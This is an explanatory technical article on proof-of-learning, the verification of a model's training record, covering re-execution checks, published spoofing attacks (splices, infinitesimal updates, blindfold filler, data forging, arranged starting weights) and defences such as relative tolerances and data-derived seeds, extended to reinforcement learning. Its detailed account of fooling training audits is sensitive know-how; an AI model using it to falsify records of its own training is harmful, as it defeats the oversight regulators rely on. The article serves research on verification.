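# Faking a proof-of-learning when the developer generates its own training data

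## Proofs of learning and reinforcement learning

A proof-of-learning is a record that a developer keeps while training a machine-learning model, and that an outside party can later test by repeating parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea for two uses. If a model leaks and two companies both claim it, the record helps settle which of them trained it. If a company outsources training to computers it does not control, the record lets it check that the training was done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) later sketched a third use, in which governments enforce rules on large training runs, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on certain data, by requiring developers to keep these records and answer to inspectors for them.

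In each case one party, the prover, trains the model and must show how, and another party, the verifier, checks the account. The account is the training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings, and copies of the model that the prover saved during training. A spoof is a transcript that passes the verifier's checks although the stated training never took place.

Proof-of-learning schemes were first developed for training on data that exists before the run starts. Developers of language models now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the text it learns from. This gives a prover more freedom to fabricate part of the training record, because nobody could have fixed the data beforehand. How much more depends on the checks and the training method.

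### Gradient steps, checkpoints and segments

A neural network is a long list of numbers, the weights, plus fixed rules for turning an input into an output with them. Training changes the weights a little at a time. At each step the trainer takes a small batch of examples, scores the network's errors on them with a single number, the loss, and computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the step moves every weight against its slope:

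$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(W_{t-1})$$

Here $W_t$ is all the weights after step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 3 moves to 1.7. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, a smaller and a larger one, on 50,000 pictures each. With 128 pictures to a batch, one pass through the data (an epoch) took 390 steps, and 200 epochs took 78,000.

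A step uses only the current weights, the batch and the settings, unless the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also keeps running averages of past gradients. Many optimizers do, and Shavit notes that the prover should then save those averages too. Anyone with a saved copy of this state, called a checkpoint, can resume the run from that point without repeating earlier steps. The steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment. A verifier who has both checkpoints and the segment's data can redo just that segment.

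### The original scheme

During training the prover logs four things: the weights after every $k$ steps, a list of which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings used at each step. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file that matches an existing fingerprint. The prover can therefore keep the data private until the verifier asks for it, but cannot invent data afterwards to suit the weights. The prover encrypts the whole log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the result with a timestamp. The timestamp shows that the prover published the log before any thief who later presents a copy.

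The verifier first checks the initial checkpoint. Otherwise, someone who had stolen a finished model could present its weights as a lucky starting point and log a few honest training steps from there. Fresh training begins with random weights from a known distribution, usually a normal distribution or a uniform one of a stated width, so the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the layer's weights and that of the claimed distribution. It then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the weights came from the claimed distribution. The verifier rejects the proof if any layer's p-value falls below a set threshold.

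With a threshold of 0.01, Jia and colleagues found that, on average, the smaller network failed this test after seven training steps and the larger after one, when both still classified pictures barely better than chance. A prover who starts from an existing model, as developers often do, must also supply a proof for that model and for any earlier model it was trained from, back to a random start.

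Then comes re-execution. For a chosen segment the verifier compares the data with the logged hashes, loads the checkpoint $W_t$, runs the $k$ steps with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at a version of the next checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if this lies close enough to the checkpoint that the prover reported:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two lists of weights, and the tolerance $\delta$ is the largest distance that the verifier accepts as hardware noise.

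Re-executing every segment would take as much computation as the training did, so the verifier checks only some of them. Jia and colleagues sort the segments of each epoch by how far the weights moved and re-execute the $Q$ segments with the largest movement. Honest steps tend to be short, since long ones overshoot, while a forger who skips work has to move the weights a long way in some step. They tested this on a splice, in which the thief trains a fresh network briefly, jumps to the stolen weights, and adds one epoch of honest fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Every segment is genuine except the jump. A verifier who re-executed 200 random steps would have had a one in 390 chance of checking the jump. But the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated networks, far longer than any honest step, so checking the largest update in each epoch was enough to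 find it.

Under this rule, the verifier repeats a fraction $Qk/S$ of the training, where $S$ is the number of steps in an epoch. With a checkpoint every 12 steps and one check per epoch, the verifier repeats 2,400 of the 78,000 steps, or about 3%, and the prover has to store 6,500 checkpoints. Saving only once per epoch cuts the storage to 200 checkpoints, but each epoch is then a single segment, so the verifier has to redo the entire run.

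Jia and colleagues also point out a weakness in the rule. A forger who knows $Q$ can put $Q$ genuine but enormous steps into each epoch, using a very high learning rate, and the verifier will use all its checks on those. They suggest checking more steps, checking some at random, or testing the model's accuracy during training, since such steps would probably reduce it sharply. Their wider argument, that a forger must do at least as much work as the trainer, relied partly on a conjecture about how much computation it takes to run training backwards from the final weights, and other researchers have since published spoofs that need less computation.

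### Why the verifier cannot demand an exact match

A tolerance of zero would leave a forger the least room, but it is hard to achieve on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run nearly all of this training. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. Horace He's 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a two-line example in which adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. A GPU splits a long sum across many cores, and the rounding depends on how the sum is split.

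He shows that the grouping of the additions usually changes because the chip, the software version or the shape of the input has changed, rather than because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave results identical to the last bit every time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) traces the differences to high-performance matrix libraries, which choose among many routines according to the chip generation and the size of the matrices, and to arithmetic units that round differently from one generation to the next. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports a result that is 0 on one NVIDIA chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. A few operations do vary even on a single machine. For example, one common routine for the gradients of attention, a central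 operation in language models, still adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

These differences are minute, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in the starting weights and got very different final models. Jia and colleagues measured the drift on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks. When they repeated the smaller network's whole training run with the same starting weights and data order, the result was 0.955 from the original. Switching on the software's deterministic mode reduced this only to 0.569, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help the larger network at all. When they redid one step at a time, the drift stayed within about 0.001.

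The tolerance belongs in the space between those figures, above the worst error of an honest re-execution and well below the distance between unrelated models. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, put it two orders of magnitude below the latter. The right value shifts with the hardware, the network, the learning rate and the length of the segment, so the verifier has to calibrate it for each run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a relative measure, which divides the error by the distance that the weights travelled in the segment:

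$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the reported checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat W_i$ is the result of the verifier's re-execution. An error of one unit is negligible if the weights moved a thousand units, but serious if they moved only two. With either measure, the verifier accepts any error within the tolerance, whether it came from hardware noise or from the prover.

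Training can be made exactly repeatable, but it then runs more slowly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained with a fixed order for every sum, both inside each chip and across the network between machines. The run also avoided computational shortcuts that vary between chips. Anyone can replay a single step of it on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit. Gensyn measured the run as about five times slower than optimized PyTorch, the standard training software, on 48 GPUs, and nearly seven times slower on eight. Few developers would accept that slowdown for a very large model today, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce it. The run used a fixed body of text, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when the model generates its own training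 data.

### Three claims and their adversaries

A transcript can back claims of different strength, and the verifier has to expect a different kind of cheat for each.

The weakest claim, and the one proof-of-learning originally addressed, is that the prover did the work of training the model. The adversary is an outsider who has stolen the model. Jia and colleagues assume this thief has the final weights, the network's design, the training settings and the full dataset, but none of the random choices of the original run. A spoof succeeds only if it takes less work than the original training. They treat a thief who does the full amount of work as honest, because that thief has in effect trained the model.

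A proof-of-training-data supports the claim that a stated dataset produced the model. Choi and colleagues define it for a different adversary, a developer who did train the model, but on data that the rules forbid, and who misreports that data. This developer has the true training transcript. It may also use more computation than the original training did, because the protocol must reject, with high probability, a spoof from any adversary whose computation is feasible.

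Choi and colleagues split the task into faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the verifier catches checkpoints that the reported data could not have produced, which re-execution tests. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights under honest training. Re-execution cannot test uniqueness, since every segment of such a run would pass. To ensure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed for the starting weights and data order from the dataset, but they state that this method does not carry over to reinforcement learning. They also concede that any check that needs much less computation than full retraining will miss a handful of altered examples, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

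Shavit's definition is the most demanding. A proof-of-training-transcript has to establish the training data and its order, the learning rates, the loss function, the random seed and the other settings. The adversary again knows the true transcript and may spend more than the original run cost. His example is a developer who would pay double to carry out a forbidden run without detection. Since a forger with enough resources might always succeed, the definition sets a minimum time for forgery. A protocol is $J$-efficient and $F$-hard if the verifier needs at most time $J$ and producing a spoof that the verifier is likely to accept takes at least time $F$. A transcript is a spoof if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount.

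The training settings matter because some rules may apply to them. A government might cap the share of steps that a developer trains by reinforcement learning, or the total computing power of a run. A developer could evade such a cap by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped, and the data alone would not reveal this. In reinforcement learning, the settings also include how the model generates its training text and how the trainer scores it, so this part of the claim matters more.

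Shavit and Choi et al. both assume that the prover cheats only when fairly sure it won't be caught, which favours the verifier. Neither paper offers a protocol with a security proof.

### Reinforcement learning on one small task

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The model's rule for assigning these probabilities is called its policy, written $\pi$, and a text it writes for a task is called a rollout. The probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a rollout with probability 0.36. Trainers work with the natural logarithm, here about −1.02, because it turns the product into a sum.

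Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, and the policy writes four rollouts. A small program reads the final number in each and gives a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward $R$ | Advantage $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 408 | 1 | +0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 398 | 0 | −0.25 |
| $x_3$ | 418 | 0 | −0.25 |
| $x_4$ | 308 | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 0.25, and the advantage of a rollout is its reward minus that average. The update is then

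$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(x_i)$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(x_i)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of text $x_i$ fastest. The step moves along that direction with weight 0.75 for the correct rollout and against it with weight 0.25 for each wrong one. The sign is plus because the trainer maximizes reward, whereas ordinary training minimizes a loss. If all four rollouts had reached 408, every advantage would be zero and the task would contribute nothing to the step.

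Real runs sum over many tasks and add refinements, such as dividing the advantages by their spread or limiting how much one update can change the policy, but the core stays the same. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that drew eight attempts for each task of writing provably correct code, scored them with a proof checker, and weighted each attempt relative to its group. The run made an estimated 199,662 calls to the checker. The policy in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) also writes several rollouts for each problem.

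Given the four texts and their advantages, a verifier can re-execute this step like any other. The formula takes the texts as it finds them, though, and its justification depends on where they came from. The trainer wants to raise the average reward, which is $\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)$ over all texts $x$ that the policy could write. Since $\nabla \pi(x) = \pi(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)$, the gradient of that average is

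$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)$$

which is the average of $R\,\nabla\log\pi$ over texts drawn from $\pi$. Four rollouts give a rough estimate of it, provided that the policy itself drew them. Subtracting the group's average reward makes the estimate less noisy and, on average, leaves its direction alone.

Training is on-policy when the rollouts for each update come from the weights being updated. It is off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older checkpoint, a different model, or a human writer. A trainer can compensate with importance weighting, which multiplies each rollout's term in the update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the source. For example, a text that the source was twice as likely to write as the current policy would count half as much.

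Even training designed to be on-policy is usually slightly off-policy. The software that generates rollouts and the software that computes gradients use different routines, and rounding makes their policies differ slightly. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems in three ways to test how much this matters. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. With importance weighting, training ran smoothly, and the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stayed around 0.001. When the lab made the generating and training software agree bit for bit, the divergence was exactly zero and training ran smoothly without any correction. An honest prover with ordinary software therefore reports rollouts from a policy very close to the checkpoint in the transcript but not identical to it, so a verifier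 checking whether that checkpoint could have written them needs a tolerance there too.

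## How proofs of learning have been faked

Re-execution shows only whether the stated data and settings carry one checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance. To conclude that the stated training took place, the verifier also has to assume that data which reproduces an update must have caused it, that small updates need no check, that starting weights which look random were random, and that neighbouring checkpoints come from one run. Researchers have published ways to break each of these assumptions.

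Most of the spoofs come from two papers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published the first spoofs that took less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, criticized that work and found spoofs that took much less computation. The second paper's eight authors include all seven people who proposed proof-of-learning.

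In both papers the forger has stolen the final weights but does not have the log of the training run. Both groups tested the two image classifiers from the original scheme, and neither tested a language model. The smaller classifier is ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights and was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The larger is ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

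### Data that reproduces an update need not have caused it

Different training data can produce the same model update. A forger can therefore start from an update and search for data that produces it. That data passes the check when a verifier re-executes the training step, even though the model never learned from it.

In the most extreme version of this idea, the first attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the thief trains a fresh network honestly for a while and then presents one batch of doctored pictures that supposedly moves it the rest of the way to the stolen weights. The attack mostly failed. On CIFAR-10 it took about as long as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607), and its proof had an error of 0.28, against 0.033 for the honest proof, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks. Zhang and colleagues call it a strawman. Fang and colleagues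 tried to build it and could not get it to converge. They also write that its inventors never evaluated it, although Zhang and colleagues' paper does contain a small table of results.

They suggest that the failure occurred because one CIFAR picture can produce only a tiny part of all possible updates, as a picture consists of 3,072 numbers and an update to ResNet-20 of about 270,000. This comparison somewhat understates what the attack could do, since it used a batch of 128 pictures, or about 393,000 numbers. But pixels take only whole values from 0 to 255, while the numbers in an update vary almost continuously, which also limits the updates a batch can produce.

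A developer who did train the model, and wants to hide some of the data, has an easier task than a thief. It already has the true transcript of real updates, and needs only to find other data that gives nearly the same updates. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model on request. A company could use a forged transcript to claim that it had retrained without the data when it had changed nothing. They state that forging is not an attack on proof-of-learning, where the thief lacks the transcript. But the adversary in a proof-of-training-data is the developer, who has the transcript and so could use forging to hide data.

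Forging is possible because of averaging. In plain gradient descent, the update from a batch is the average of the updates that its examples would produce singly, and averages of large samples from one source come out alike. If the single updates have mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, then the update $g_B$ from a batch of $b$ examples satisfies

$$P\big(\lVert g_B - \mu\rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

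With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a batch of 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of straying that far from the mean, and a batch of 10,000 has at most a 1% chance. Two batches that both stay within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so a verifier with a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$ cannot tell them apart. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a developer who can choose the batch size and draw as much data as it likes can extend almost any dataset to a larger one that can be forged using a completely different dataset.

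They tested forging on LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. To remove a picture from the record, they replaced a batch that contained it with a batch of the remaining pictures that produced a similar update. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$, even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the dataset. With batches of 1,000, it was about $10^{-6}$. They doubt that further limits on the log would prevent forging, and suggest combining cryptographic proofs of the computation with controls on where the data came from.

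Whether $10^{-6}$ is small depends on how much two honest computations differ, which this experiment did not measure. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference by training four networks and recomputing every step ten times. The networks had between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights and were trained on a table of personal records, handwritten digits, colour pictures and film reviews. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest honest error was between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$, and network size and batch size made little difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that makes training faster, the largest honest error reached $6 \times 10^{-4}$.

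The published forging methods did badly by this measure. When Suliman and colleagues used them to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least four orders of magnitude larger than the honest noise, or at least two in bfloat16. When they replaced a single example, the error ranged from within a factor of ten of the noise to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. The closest swaps were in bfloat16 with batches of 100, where some errors were no larger than the noise.

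Swaps worked best for examples the network already handled well, because these have small gradients and contribute little to the average. But each training example recurs every epoch, so a developer who wants it out of the record has to replace it every time, including early in training, when its gradient tends to be large. This leaves room to swap a few examples in large batches, with low-precision arithmetic and a loose tolerance. Choi and colleagues likewise concede that a check that uses little compute will miss a handful of altered examples.

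The result also depends on a well-chosen tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who calibrates the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ on one type of GPU. That verifier would reject an honest developer who trained on another type, because the error between the two can reach $10^{-6}$. If the verifier loosens the tolerance to accept honest developers, some forgeries pass too. They report that Baluta and colleagues accept no error at all, because the original hardware, software and random seeds reproduce a run exactly. Suliman and colleagues' own tests confirmed this for one machine in deterministic mode, but the verifier does not always have that machine.

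A forger would avoid this problem with different data that gave exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a batch of one example in a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. But if the batch is large enough compared with the first layer, infinitely many altered batches give the same gradient. The researchers built one from 32 pictures of digits, with an error of about $10^{-7}$. The altered pictures need not be valid, since their pixel values can fall outside the permitted range or between whole numbers. Nobody knows an efficient way to find valid ones, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that there may not be one. A verifier should therefore check that every example in the transcript is valid.

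### Updates too small to fail

A fixed tolerance can miss faked segments. If the movement the prover reports for a segment and the movement the verifier computes are both far smaller than the tolerance, their difference is also below it, whatever the data was.

In the more successful spoofs in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, the checkpoints lead from a starting point to the stolen weights in steps smaller than the verifier's tolerance. The transcript pairs these checkpoints with images altered so that the network has almost nothing left to learn from them. On CIFAR-10, the alteration cut the squared length of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12 without visibly changing the images. When the verifier re-executes a segment, the weights hardly move, so the result lies within the tolerance of the next checkpoint.

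These faked transcripts contain fewer steps than an honest one. A spoof with too few steps fails the check, and one with too many takes more computation than real training, so each attack works only within a range of step counts. Zhang and colleagues altered the batches either one at a time or a whole segment at once. They also tried a third network, ResNet-18, on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

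| Training data | Network | Steps in honest training | Steps in a successful spoof, batches altered singly | Steps in a successful spoof, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

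Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier cannot prevent spoofing by requiring a minimum number of steps. Their figures support this for ImageNet, where the longest spoof had nearly as many steps as the honest run. On CIFAR-10, the longest spoof had only a thirteenth as many steps as the honest run, so a minimum would have caught it.

Other obvious defences did poorly. Accuracy could rise across the spoof's checkpoints roughly as it does in a real run, so periodic accuracy tests would not expose it. Comparing the thief's dataset with the owner's did not help, because the spoof still worked when the two held separate halves of CIFAR-10. The spoof also took less time than honest training, even when the thief used the weakest of four GPUs and the owner the strongest.

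The strength of these attacks is disputed. Fang and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, which requires a generous tolerance. For CIFAR-100, the tolerance was a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier, not the forger, should choose the interval, and when they shortened it to ten steps on CIFAR-100, the attack no longer converged. However, Zhang and colleagues had read the original proposal as recommending one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, and had chosen a stricter interval. A ten-step interval also requires an honest prover to store ten times as many checkpoints.

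The objections had begun with *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a blog post by Fang, Jia and colleagues. They noticed that even the errors for honest proofs in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than those in the original work. They had seen errors that small only when the same machine did both the training and the re-execution, so they inferred, without having the code at the time, that Zhang and colleagues had tested that way.

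Zhang and colleagues had counted three gradient computations for each round of altering the data, but later timing measurements showed that the figure was roughly fourteen.

The blog post concluded that these weaknesses were easy to address if the prover published only a hash of the data, which would keep the data from the thief. The paper that followed undercut this by presenting a spoof that needs no training data, which Fang and colleagues call the infinitesimal update attack. In the transcript, the forger reports settings under which the weights barely move whatever the batch contains, and so can list any data. The forger does no training, and the work for each segment is no more than running the network once on an input.

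This attack was more than 40 times faster than the 2021 attack in every case, and its errors were smaller, by more than a factor of ten on CIFAR-100. It passed a verifier who re-executed every segment. Using shorter segments does not stop it, because the forger can always claim smaller movements.

The fix is a tolerance that shrinks with the movement. If $g$ is the movement that the prover reports for a segment and $g'$ the one that the verifier computes, Fang and colleagues require

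$$\lVert g - g'\rVert < \alpha \min\big(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose the fixed tolerance is 0.01, the reported movement 0.004 and the recomputed one a millionth. The difference is just under 0.004 and passes the fixed test, but it is thousands of times larger than the smaller movement, so it fails the new one. The rule also limits the angle between the two movements, which matters because an honest rounding error should seldom turn an update round.

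With $\alpha = 1$ it rejected both the new attack and the 2021 one. It still accepted an honest run with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in all five repetitions. Choi and colleagues' relative measure works the same way. In this example it is almost 2, its maximum.

Zhang and colleagues had suggested a simpler change, a looser tolerance early in training and a tighter one later, but noted that a forger could adapt by placing the later checkpoints closer together. They also considered a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which would be sound but require an overwhelming amount of extra computation. The relative tolerance stops every attack known in 2022, but nobody has proved that it stops all attacks. Fang and colleagues proved that a smallest tolerance exists for any share of honest steps that the verifier wants to accept. How to compute that tolerance is an open problem,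 because it depends on the chips, the software and the stage of training.

### Starting weights that only look random

Strides are easier to keep short if the starting weights are close to the final ones. The check on the starting weights is meant to prevent this, because a randomly initialized network is normally far from a trained one. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares only the distribution of a layer's values with the claimed distribution. It ignores each value's position in the network, which determines what the network does and how far it is from another network.

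The 2021 spoofs exploit this gap. Zhang and colleagues drew random starting values from the required distribution but arranged them so that the network began as close as possible to the stolen weights. A test that ignores positions cannot detect this, however strict its threshold. Zhang and colleagues do not separately report how much the arrangement shortened the distance, and they propose no remedy for this method.

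This can be remedied if the verifier can dictate the random draw of the starting weights. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset, and that seed fixes the value of the weight at every position. The verifier then regenerates the starting weights and compares them one by one, without a statistical test.

### Checkpoints that never belonged to one run

When the verifier re-executes a segment, it confirms that the segment's end follows from its beginning, but the segments it skips remain unchecked. The rule of checking the largest updates caught the splice, but it works only if a false segment produces one of those updates.

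Fang and colleagues carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, in which very large but genuine updates use up the verifier's checks. In this attack, which they call the blindfold attack, the rest of each epoch is filler that no training produced. The genuine updates do not connect to one another, so the checkpoints never formed a single run. Fang and colleagues tested the attack against a verifier who re-executed five updates per epoch, a number the forger knew. All the checks fell on the genuine updates and the transcript passed, although the forger had done real training for only those five segments of each epoch.

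The experiment did not include the accuracy test that Jia and colleagues had suggested as a defence.

Random checks would work better against this attack than against the splice. If five of an epoch's 39 segments are genuine, a single random check lands on filler 87% of the time, and two checks in different epochs both miss it less than 2% of the time. This works only if the verifier picks the segments after the prover has handed over the transcript, and if the tolerance scales with the movement. Otherwise the filler, which consists of small movements, also passes. The verifier also needs the largest-update rule to catch the splice.

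Neither rule is guaranteed to select an invalid update whenever the transcript contains one. Fang and colleagues call a selection with that guarantee a representative subset. The whole transcript is one, but to check all of it the verifier must repeat the training, and nobody knows how to find a smaller one. Fang and colleagues argue that the choice would have to take account of how updates depend on one another, while the largest-update rule treats each in isolation.

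### Whether a genuine run can be cheap

Every successful spoof contains something false, which a better check could in principle expose. A thief might instead look for a transcript that has only valid steps, ends at the stolen weights, and takes less work to produce than the original training. No improvement to re-execution would catch such a transcript. Jia and colleagues argued that finding one is impossible, and Fang and colleagues asked whether anyone can prove that.

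Nobody yet knows whether having the final weights lets a thief fake a proof-of-learning with less computation than honest training, because the answer depends on unsolved questions about how networks learn. For simple models with a single best set of weights, any thief who trains to the end reaches the same weights as the owner. Deep networks have many good solutions, and separate training runs end far apart. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with the same data and method, changing only the random choices. The final weights were about 71 apart, which is more than the norm of the weight vector itself, about 55. A thief would therefore need to steer training towards the stolen weights.

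Their attempts to steer training toward the stolen model failed. They first tested whether a thief could do it by reordering the training data. At the start of training and again after 200 epochs, they tried a separate step on each training picture, and none moved the network closer. Next they let the thief invent data, but lowering the training loss conflicted with approaching the stolen model. A specially altered optimizer, which a real verifier would not have to allow, brought the weights steadily closer, but the distance was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training.

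Fang and colleagues believe no such method exists today, but concede that experiments cannot rule one out and that progress in learning theory might produce one. They conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure.

Instead they fall back on the original scheme's hashes and timestamp, and want the prover to show the data only to the verifier. A forger then has to fabricate data before learning which segments the verifier will pick, so spoofs that depend on doctored data take more work. This does not stop the infinitesimal update attack, which works with any data, so the verifier still needs the relative tolerance.

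## Committing to the training data in advance

Most known spoofs depend on the forger being able to choose starting weights or data that lead to a known endpoint. In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed a rule to limit this freedom. The prover still decides which examples go into the dataset, but the dataset then determines the starting weights and the order in which the run uses the examples.

### A seed computed from the data

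The prover applies a public hash function $H$ to each of its $a$ training examples, which gives the hashes $h_1$ to $h_a$. It joins these end to end, adds a number $u$, and hashes the whole string again:

$$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_a \,\|\, u)$$

The sign $\|$ stands for joining, and the result $s$ is the seed. Two public generators then expand this short number into long sequences that look random but are the same for anyone who starts from the same seed. The first generator produces the starting weights, $W_0 = G_r(s)$. The second produces a shuffled order of the examples, $S = G_p(s)$. The prover has to train in that order and keeps the last examples out of training as a validation set.

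The prover picks $u$, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment from a different start without changing the data. This allows about 4.3 billion seeds per dataset. The verifier needs only the hashes of the examples to recompute the seed, run both generators, and compare the results with the transcript.

If the prover changes one bit of one example, the seed changes, and so do all the starting weights and the entire order. Choi and colleagues treat $H$ as a perfectly random function, though they acknowledge that no real hash function is one. Under that assumption, a prover who wants particular starting weights or a particular order can only guess and check, and for a network with millions of weights the search would never finish.

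### Why the prover cannot fit the data to the weights

Suppose a forger wants an example $d$ that pushes the network towards some target at step $t$. The gradient of $d$ depends on the weights $W_{t-1}$, so the forger needs to know them. But $W_{t-1}$ depends on the starting weights and every earlier batch. These depend on the seed, which depends on $d$. Editing $d$ therefore changes the starting weights and the step at which the run reaches $d$. The forger could retrain to find the new weights and edit $d$ again, but that edit would change the seed too.

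Choi and colleagues note that a developer could get around this with data that pushes a network in the chosen direction whatever its weights are. They know of no method for making such data under ordinary training, but it would be easy with dishonest training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI development, describes a prover whose "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Such code produces the chosen weights from any starting point, so the verifier also has to read the code and confirm that it performs gradient steps.

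Choi and colleagues argue informally that a forger has no realistic chance of reaching the target by honestly training a deep network on a different dataset. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes the same thing. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such rearrangements. Training treats them all alike, so a run from a random start is as likely to end at any rearranged version of the target as at the target itself. If the versions lie far apart, the forger would have to train from impossibly many random seeds. The argument fails for models with a single best set of weights, such as linear ones, and Choi and colleagues leave open exactly when the versions lie far apart.

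Shavit suggested a related commitment earlier in 2023. In his scheme, AI chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and inspectors later ask for a transcript that explains them. He proposed that the chip also record a hash of the data and settings before the run begins. The prover then has to commit to the data and settings before the weights exist, so it cannot design a false transcript around them. Shavit's scheme relies on the chip's log to show which came first, but the seed rule needs no such record because nobody can compute the starting weights without the finished dataset.

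### Uniqueness without faithfulness

The seed ensures that each model has only one valid transcript. Without a rule about the starting weights, the prover could easily write a second honest-looking transcript by claiming that the random starting weights happened to equal the final ones and that training took no steps. Suliman and colleagues point out that if two transcripts for one model both passed, the verifier would have to accept that the developer both did and did not train on the same examples.

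Committing to the data in advance does not guarantee faithfulness, the match between the checkpoints and the reported data. A developer can assemble a permissible dataset, derive the seed, start from the correct weights, and then train on forbidden batches between the declared ones. The seed and the declared order would still be correct, so the verifier has to examine the checkpoints to catch this.

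The final version of Choi and colleagues' paper drops the two terms and lists four attacks instead. The prover may forge a second honest-looking transcript, skip data it claims to have trained on, train on data it does not declare, or report neighbouring checkpoints without having trained from one to the next. The seed addresses only the first of these.

### The memorization test

For the other attacks Choi and colleagues wanted a check cheap enough to run on every segment, and they found one in a habit of language models. Shortly after training on a text, a model predicts it better than comparable text it has not seen. They measure this as

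$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on the validation set} - \text{loss on } d$$

with both losses computed at the weights $W$. The test uses the jump in $M$ from one checkpoint to the next. If the validation loss stays at 3.0 while the loss on $d$ falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the jump is 0.1.

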